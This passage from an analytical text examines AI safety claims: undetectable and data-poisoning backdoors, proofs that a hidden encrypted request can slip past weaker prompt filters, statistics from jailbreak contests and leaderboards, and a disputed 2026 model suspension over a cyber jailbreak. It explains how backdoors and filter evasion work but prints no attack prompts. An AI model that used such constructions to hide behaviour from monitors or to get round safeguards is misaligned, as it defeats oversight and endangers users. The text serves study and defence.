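One construction works for any classifier and assumes only that digital signatures are hard to forge. In outline, the altered classifier checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce, and changes its answer if it does. Someone who can query the classifier but not inspect it has no realistic chance of finding even one input on which it differs from the original.

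The other constructions withstand a detector that also sees the weights and the training data. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm honestly and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this tampering is undetectable for two simple methods. The proof for random Fourier features, which fits a linear classifier to random wave-like functions of the input, assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for a one-layer ReLU network assumes that it is hard to find a densely connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

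Undetectable backdoors also limit certification. Suppose a training method produces robust classifiers but has an undetectable backdoor. An efficient certifier that approved the honest classifiers would have to reject the backdoored ones, because every input to them has an adversarial perturbation. It would therefore detect the backdoor, so no such certifier can exist for that method. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that are undetectable to detectors with full access, but only for the two simple methods.

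They also suggest ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. If it knew how large the secret alterations were, it could add noise to each application, although a company that expected the noise could plan for larger alterations. Further training may not help, because they show how to make the signature backdoor survive it.

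Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that a more common kind of backdoor cannot be hidden this well. In data poisoning, the attacker's secret rule for which inputs trigger the bad behaviour reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too:

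∀ poisoning method that installs a rule ∃ efficient defender who recovers it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The result does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoors are planted through the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender has a representative sample of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and getting one may be the hardest part in practice.

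### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A prompt filter normally has to be much cheaper to run than the model behind it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that such a filter can fail completely. Let G be a source of varied, innocent prompts. Then

∀G ∃(G′, M′) ∀ filter much faster than M′: the filter cannot tell prompts from G′ and G apart,

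where G′ is a source of harmful prompts and M′ is a language model that obeys them. The construction has three parts:

1. G chooses its words with random bits. G′ uses an encrypted harmful request in place of those bits. Encrypted text looks random, so the resulting prompt looks like any other from G.
2. The key to the encryption is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number many times over and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The squarings must be done one after another, unless one knows the prime factors of n.
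3. M′ recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A much faster filter does not have time to solve the puzzle.

The proof supplies the attack, and the failure is harmful by design. But M′ is built for the purpose, so the theorem does not show that any prompt gets past a filter for a model that a developer already has. Ball and colleagues accept that M′ is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They also point to language models that behave differently in training and in use. These are good reasons for caution about a model from an untrusted source, which is the case they set out to study.

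Their other results use a different order of choices or different assumptions. In the last row, H is the standard for judging which outputs are harmful.

| What the filter checks | Order of choices | Filters covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | ∀G ∃(G′, M′) ∀ filter | much faster than M′ | time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts, when G′ and M′ share a secret key | ∀G ∃(G′, M′) ∀ filter | any that run in polynomial time | one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse |
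| Prompts, when M′ has a public key | ∃M′ ∀G ∃G′ ∀ filter | any that run in polynomial time | public-key encryption |
| Outputs | ∀M ∃(M′, H) ∀ filter | any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | time-lock puzzles |

With a public key, one model M′ works for every source of innocent prompts, whereas the other two results about prompts allow a different model for each source. Ball and colleagues show that a filter that rewords prompts also fails if the hidden message can survive the permitted rewording, as a robust watermark would.

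The result on outputs is the furthest from practice, because H comes after M in the order of quantifiers. The proof hides a puzzle in the text and defines the text as harmful according to the puzzle's solution, whereas a developer starts with some idea of what is harmful and then builds a filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is meant for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a long business plan that excludes certain customers without saying so.

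## What a red team's success or failure shows

A red team that breaks a system produces an attack that other people can run and check, which many impossibility theorems do not provide. Logicians call such an example a witness. A single witness a proves ∃a B(f, a) and so refutes ∀a ¬B(f, a), however the testers found it. A red team that fails has shown only that its own attempts did not work, so the value of its report depends on who searched, with what methods and for how long.

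### What a witness proves

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced feasible attack plans in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. With f ranging over the four platforms, the result is

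∀f ∃q ∃a: B(f, q, a).

GAO did not show that any platform would help with both scenarios, or that one prompt works on all four.

A witness also applies only to the system the testers attacked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The repaired system is a new f, and the old prompt may no longer work on it. Other prompts may still work, so stopping one witness does not show that no attack works.

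### The rule of three

If a system fails each of n independent trials with the same probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If p were any larger, a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance. No failures in n trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. For n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%.

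The bound concerns the average over whatever source the trials came from. If testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from a pool of 100 million and none works, they can be 95% confident that

Pr over a drawn from the pool [B(f, a)] ≤ 0.1%.

The pool could still contain 100,000 working prompts. An attacker who has some idea of what they look like will not draw at random, and may find one on the first try. The attacker may also use a prompt from outside the pool. The rule of three is therefore a sound way to estimate how often ordinary users will run into a failure, provided that the trials resemble ordinary use, but it does not limit how often someone who chooses the inputs can succeed.

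### Constitutional Classifiers

Thousands of hours of red-teaming are not necessarily thousands of trials. The best-known case is a set of tests that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran on a defence against universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and extracts highly detailed harmful information. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot check the answers.

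An "approach" may be a procedure that writes a different text for each query, so a contest's judges must decide how much a jailbreak can change between queries and still count as the same jailbreak.

The defence uses two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

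Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement, reports 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give. At full detail, nobody got answers to more than six.

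Participants extracted some harmful information, so ∃q ∃a B(f, q, a) was true of this system. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, and refusing too much makes a system harder for a red team to break. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index, accounts for this by scoring models on answering harmless requests as well as on refusing harmful ones.

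One submission looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues attribute its success to a deployment error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged a reply. The submission was a counterexample to the robustness of the deployed system, which is what a real attacker would have faced, but not to the robustness of the classifiers themselves.

A later version refused ordinary traffic at a rate within 0.38 percentage points of the unguarded model's and needed 23.7% more computing power. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants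 did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

Of the other three participants, two got detailed answers to all eight questions with jailbreaks that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Their results establish ∀q ∃a but not ∃a ∀q. This difference matters to the judges, but an attacker who only wants the eight answers would not care about it. The third participant's jailbreak was borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last one the participant had to supply parts of the answer, which an attacker who did not already know the answer could not do.

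The two tests' results may be consistent. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a search of 4,720 hours will find none about 28% of the time. This comparison is rough because the systems and questions differed, and the rate was clearly not steady. There were no successes in five days and then four in two days, which suggests that participants were learning as they went and that their attempts were not independent.

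Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and moved its bounty participants to that model (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The successor's outside testers included the British and American governments' AI institutes and FAR.AI. Outsiders cannot learn much from the absence of published jailbreaks, because Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose any they find without the company's consent, even after a fix.

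### The AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about the set searched in FAR.AI's own tests from the summer of 2026. The researchers started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that combine into more than 100 million variants. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

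Running every variant on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team tested them in three stages. A variant first had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team ran the variants that passed both stages on all 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal for that model and domain.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
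|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal among 500 expert variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | above $14,000 | above $14,000 |

The cost of a jailbreak depends on what the attacker is assumed to do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that cyber was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok 4.5, at an average of $24, which is the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and then confirms that the best ones are reliable. For that attacker, cyber costs $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 was jailbroken. Without the screening step, it costs $954.

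The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. If none of n tested variants is universal, then with 95% confidence at most 3/n of the pool is universal, and a random searcher would have to test at least n/3 variants on average to find one. The estimate, $14,200 before rounding, is the cost of testing n/3 variants. It is the same for every combination of model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it reflects the size of the test and does not rank those models against each other. Testing ten times as many variants without a success would have raised it about tenfold.

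Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k", which is too strong because the figure is a lower limit on an average. If the true share were exactly 3/n, an attacker searching at random would have about a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much. An attacker who does not search at random could succeed for far less.

With T for the 1,500 variants tested and Q for the 72 requests in a domain, the findings are

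∃Q ∃a∈T: a succeeds on at least 75% of Q (Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro)

∀Q ∀a∈T: a did not pass all three stages on Q (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol)

The lower line does not extend to the whole pool. If the random sample was representative, up to 0.3% of the pool, about 300,000 variants, could still be universal. The lower line also does not extend to attacks outside the pool. Timm and colleagues left out every method that revises a prompt in response to the target's replies, the kind of attack Nasr and colleagues used to break twelve defences. Timm and colleagues describe their test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass and still be insecure.

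The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, although the announcement describes Grok 4.5 as broken in every domain. Errors by the automatic judges may partly explain this, since they missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks when Timm and colleagues compared them with human reviewers. At that rate, a variant that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate may be lower for the strongest jailbreaks, since the expert variants produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

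Other testers were more successful in this domain. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cisco researchers extracted information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. No model was fully resistant, which is compatible with FAR.AI's result because a model can answer some harmful queries without having a fixed jailbreak that works across most of the domain.

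### How much depends on the attacker

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert red-teamer's variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not adjusted the variants to either model. Both sets used the same techniques, so the whole difference came from knowing which ones to combine. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that knowledge did not change the number of universal variants.

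In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another to measure how the attacker's ability affects its success. They trained the attackers further to remove their refusals, then tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four attack methods. The attacker tried to make the target comply with 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked. A model's average success as an attacker rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Success against a given target fell gradually as the target's score approached the attacker's, and rapidly once the target was ahead.

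If this holds, we should expect a weak attacker to fail against a strong model whether or not the model has serious weaknesses. For example, Kurakin's team found that two older Gemini models never broke a newer one, even though the newer one could break itself. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers, whose ability is roughly fixed, will become less and less effective against newer models.

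The UK's AI Security Institute has not found that to be the main trend. Xander Davies, who works on its jailbreaking team, uses the time its experts need to break a model as a rough measure of robustness. One model took about 10 minutes to break with a public attack the team already knew, while another, released six months later, took over seven hours. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies credits developers' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In competition data, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), according to the talk's summary.

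Davies's explanation fits the 2026 results better. All four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard were their developers' flagships, yet attackers broke two of them hundreds of times and the other two not at all. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences for the stronger results. Panfilov's own data include four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their test scores predicted. The two findings are also partly about different attackers. The institute's experts invent new methods as defences improve, whereas Panfilov's attackers were models following four fixed methods.

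The time the team needs also varies within a single model. On one, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours and a jailbreak for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. A report that "the model took five hours to break" therefore needs to specify what was requested as well as who the experts were. Davies adds that the team has broken every model it tried. The claim that no attack works is therefore false for those models, although finding a working attack has come to take more effort.

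### Attempts, requests and attackers

The same contest can produce success rates that differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands, depending on what it counts. Anthropic's public demonstration involved more than 300,000 chat interactions:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions that somebody got the system to answer | 8 of 8 |
| Participants who passed all eight questions | 4 of 339, or 1.2% |
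| Participants with a universal jailbreak | 1 of 339, or 0.3% |
| Universal jailbreaks per interaction | 1 in more than 300,000 |

The first row pools everyone's efforts into a rate per request, which is the right rate for judging whether the information is out of reach. The middle rows describe how likely a participant of this kind is to succeed. The last row mostly reflects how many messages people sent, and it would have looked even better for the defence if unskilled participants had sent more.

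Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from public red-teaming contests, reports both the success rate per attempt and the number of people who succeeded. In one tally covering 26 models, 4,508 red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. 1,179 of the red-teamers (26%) achieved at least one break.

These two rates are hard to reconcile with a single success probability for everyone. The average participant sent over 1,200 messages. At 2.8% per message, even 100 independent messages would give a 94% chance of at least one break, yet 74% of participants never had one. Some may have sent only a few messages, but skill must also have varied widely. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. The average rate per message therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who had no breaks, or the successful minority that a developer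 should worry about.

A rate per message also depends on how many messages an attack is split into. An attack that always works but takes ten messages to produce one break scores 10%. Gray Swan's benchmarks partly avoid this problem by running fixed single-turn and multi-turn attacks and reporting the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures help compare models under the same attacks, but an average alone does not predict for how many requests a persistent attacker could produce a break.

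### Red-team evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the argument depends on the premise that no universal jailbreak exists, a red team can refute that premise by finding one, but no amount of unsuccessful red-teaming can establish it. Developers can defend a more limited premise, for example that few attackers with a certain level of skill will find a universal jailbreak within 25 hours.

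The rule of three can support a premise of this kind if each trial is a whole attacker instead of a single prompt. The attacker can then adapt freely within the trial. Anthropic's 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each and found no universal jailbreak. If they were independent and representative, at most about 1.6% of such people would find one with that much effort. The public demonstration, with one success among 339 participants, is consistent with that bound.

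Even a low success rate per attacker may be too high. If each of 1,000 independent attackers has a 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. A universal jailbreak is then easy to share with the other 999. Bounty participants may also differ from the attackers a safety case covers, who might have more time, more money or different skills.

Anthropic points out that its demonstration helped attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but they support a claim about detection and response, which the demonstration did not test. Requiring seven hours of expert work gives little protection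 if nobody monitors the attacker, but it may give much more if the developer bans the account in the first hour.

Timm and colleagues say that full safety cases also require detailed risk modelling and a comprehensive approach to security. Their leaderboard is better suited to ruling out a weak safety case than to completing a strong one. If a model has 385 known universal jailbreaks, its developer cannot argue that the safeguards prevent access to dangerous help. Finding none on the same test would meet one necessary condition for a safety case, but only for that version of the model and against attacks that do not adapt.

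Governments already have to act on incomplete evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. For example, before FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to the model over concerns about its cyber capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

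## A disputed case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US government order led the company to switch the model off for every user. Researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards on a cybersecurity task. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true because they have different quantifiers. Much of the dispute was about which kind of failure justifies withdrawing a model.

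### From release to redeployment

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public, with guardrails that pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* reports that these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and that more than 1,000 hours of outside bug-bounty testing had found no universal bypass.

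The UK's AI Security Institute had got further with a narrower goal. Its testers developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. One tester, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), wrote that two more days of work extended the jailbreak to "sometimes allow for multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls".

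A report from Amazon seems to have prompted the order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to either model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

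Little is public about the government's side because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, the government did not publish the order. The administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, gives a different impression. It says that the letter gave no specifics, that the evidence was only verbal, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read one codebase and fix its flaws.

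Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the work was meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is fair, the suspension had more to do with one technique than with the overall strength of the safeguards.

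### Three compatible claims

Let f be the system that Anthropic released on June 9 and f′ the system with the new classifier. Q is the set of cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards should block, T is the set of attacks that testers tried, and a₀ is Amazon's technique. The claims in the dispute are then

∃q∈Q ∃a: B(f, q, a) (some prompt gets past the safeguards on some task)

∀a∈T: a does not work on a wide range of Q (no tester has found a universal jailbreak)

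Pr [a₀ gets past f′] < 1% (the new system blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases)

Amazon's report supports the existence claim but does not refute Anthropic's claim about T, because a technique can work on one task and fail on the others. Anthropic never denied the existence claim, and wrote at launch that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

The 99% figure concerns a different system and a fixed technique. Anthropic trained the new classifier after seeing a₀. It did not publish the number of cases, what varied between them, or whether anyone had tried to adapt the technique to the new classifier. If the technique can be worded in a hundred ways, a 99% blocking rate could mean that each wording succeeds once in a hundred tries, or that one wording always succeeds and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who found the wording that works could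 use it every time.

Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" works like a danger threshold set slightly below the level where harm begins, so a prompt can get past the classifiers without obtaining anything dangerous.

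Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three categories on this basis. Let M be the requests in the safety margin and H a class of harmful requests:

| Category | What the jailbreak opens | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | a request in the safety margin | ∃a ∃q∈M: B(f, q, a) |
| Narrow harmful | a specific harmful behaviour | ∃a ∃q∈H: B(f, q, a) |
| Universal | an entire class of harmful behaviours | ∃a ∀q∈H: B(f, q, a) |

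Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. Its main evidence was a comparison with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

The exploit code is still hard to call minor. In a more detailed post in early July, Anthropic listed exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Judged by the type of task, Amazon's researchers had found a narrow harmful jailbreak, but it added almost nothing to existing tools. Anthropic's statement of June 12 had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.

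The comparison with weaker models also covers only what Amazon found. With R for the vulnerabilities in the report, Anthropic showed that

∀v∈R: some weaker model can also find v.

A cautious official would worry that the same technique could get Fable 5 to find a vulnerability outside R that no weaker model could find. The worry is reasonable because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Testing the technique on harder code would have addressed the worry more directly, but Anthropic did not report such a test.

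### Standards for withdrawing a model

The government did not publish the standard it applied. On the strictest reading, a model may stay available only if no jailbreak exists:

∀q∈Q ∀a∈A: not B(f, q, a).

Probably no leading model meets this standard. Davies's team at the UK institute had broken every model it tried, and CNAS considers all models vulnerable in principle. In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet the model was publicly available in June. Fable 5 would very likely have failed the standard on the day it returned, because the new classifier targeted only the behaviour in Amazon's report. If this was the government's standard, Anthropic was right that applying it across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

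The government's actions fit a weaker standard better, under which the developer of a very capable model must fix any jailbreak that a credible source reports. A company can meet that standard. It also explains why officials might treat Fable 5 more strictly than a weaker model with the same flaw. DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests officials were cautious about other capable models too. But under this standard, whether a model was suspended would depend on who reported what, and a developer could comply by blocking the reported technique while close variants still worked. The standard also has no measure of severity, so a trivial finding could lead to the same suspension as a catastrophic one.

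Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. This suggests a standard under which a model may stay available until someone finds a universal jailbreak. That standard depends heavily on T. A developer is more likely to meet it if it pays for less testing or if its testers use old methods. By January 2026, for example, Anthropic's newer classifiers had gone through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS. The next month, the UK institute developed a stronger automated attack that needs only a model's responses and that was not available to the earlier testers.

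GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example. In July, FAR.AI searched known techniques and found no universal jailbreak for it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has since gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. The meaning of "universal" can also be disputed, since FAR.AI sets a threshold for it, while Anthropic's statement refers to "a wide range of cyber capabilities" without setting one.

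Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and its case rested only partly on none having been found. Its strategy was to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones take a lot of effort to find, and use monitoring to shut down successful attacks quickly. To support this monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days. This strategy is a better reason to keep a model available than a failed search alone, but it requires evidence that outsiders can check about how much effort universal jailbreaks take to find and how quickly attacks are detected.

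Based on the public evidence, a recall seems out of proportion to what Amazon found. Suspending access for a few days while experts reproduced the finding and tested variants would be easier to defend, particularly if officials feared that the technique went further than the report showed. CNAS recommends a standing government process in which officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them against other companies' models, and rate the risk before deciding how to respond.

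### Combining narrow jailbreaks

Several narrow jailbreaks can be as useful to an attacker as a universal one. Suppose a cyberattack involves ten tasks that a model should refuse, and each of five jailbreaks works on a different pair. The attacker can complete all ten by using the right jailbreak for each.

The collection is harder to assemble and easier to disrupt. If each jailbreak takes an expert five hours to find, all five take 25 hours. If monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching the attacker at each of five stages, the attacker gets through all five undetected about 33% of the time. Blocking any one jailbreak also prevents two tasks, which may be enough to stop the whole attack.

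These calculations assume that the jailbreaks are unrelated. If all five are variations on one trick, finding the first may make the others easier to find, and monitoring that misses one may miss them all. An attacker may also need fewer than five, because splitting a task into harmless-looking parts can accomplish some of it without a jailbreak. Anthropic's view that narrow jailbreaks are usually of low to moderate severity is therefore sounder for a single jailbreak than for a growing collection.

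### The severity scale and its four axes

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

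| Axis | What assessors measure | Part of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | how much harm a success can do |
| Breadth | how many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the same technique works on | the range of q in ∃a ∀q |
| Ease of weaponisation | how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | the step from having a to using it |
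| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | the step from "a exists" to "the attacker has a" |

Breadth is the only axis that measures how widely a universal claim applies. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0, and one that works on many kinds of target scores high.

Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain a technique. A technique that a trusted researcher has kept confidential scores 0, while one that anyone can find online gets the full score, so a leak can make the same prompt more severe. Ease of weaponisation measures how easily an attacker who already has the technique can use it. It is low if the attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if the first or second try works, so it also reflects how much success depends on the random draws r.

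Capability gain takes priority over the other axes. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain over existing tools is zero, because every scanner already detects it.

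Capability gain therefore also contains a "for every" condition. A jailbreak offers a gain if it provides something that, for every existing tool t, the attacker could not get from t. Each new tool makes that condition harder to meet, so a jailbreak's score can fall over time even if the model and the prompt stay the same. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would probably rate CJS-0, since weaker models matched everything in the report. It would rate higher if it could also uncover flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

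Assessors can raise the total score but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with others that are still open. The last condition covers collections of narrow jailbreaks, but it leaves the decision to the assessors' judgement and gives no formula for combining scores.

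Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

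CNAS had proposed four axes in June, before Anthropic published its scale. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long series of actions. The British testers increased the depth of their Fable 5 jailbreak when they extended it from single replies to several steps of an attack. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, so this extension would affect the rating only through the other scores or an assessor's decision to raise the total.

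## How real adversaries differ from the models

Anthropic's severity scale includes how easily an attacker could obtain and use a jailbreak. Most robustness claims leave these factors out. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence and faces no consequences, but who can only use attacks from a fixed set A and is scored on each request separately. Real attackers usually know less and have fewer resources, but they have more freedom in how they attack.

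| Usual assumption | Real attackers | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the defence and has the weights | mostly guess, unless the weights are public | weaker |
| Queries are free | pay in money, labour and the risk of a ban | weaker |
| Any broken refusal counts | need an answer that works | weaker |
| The attacker changes a given input slightly | can send anything that serves their purpose | stronger |
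| Each request stands alone | can split a task into harmless-looking parts | stronger |
| Each attacker works alone | share what works | stronger |
| The defence never changes | face a developer who can patch it | weaker, if the developer hosts the model |

### Knowledge and cost

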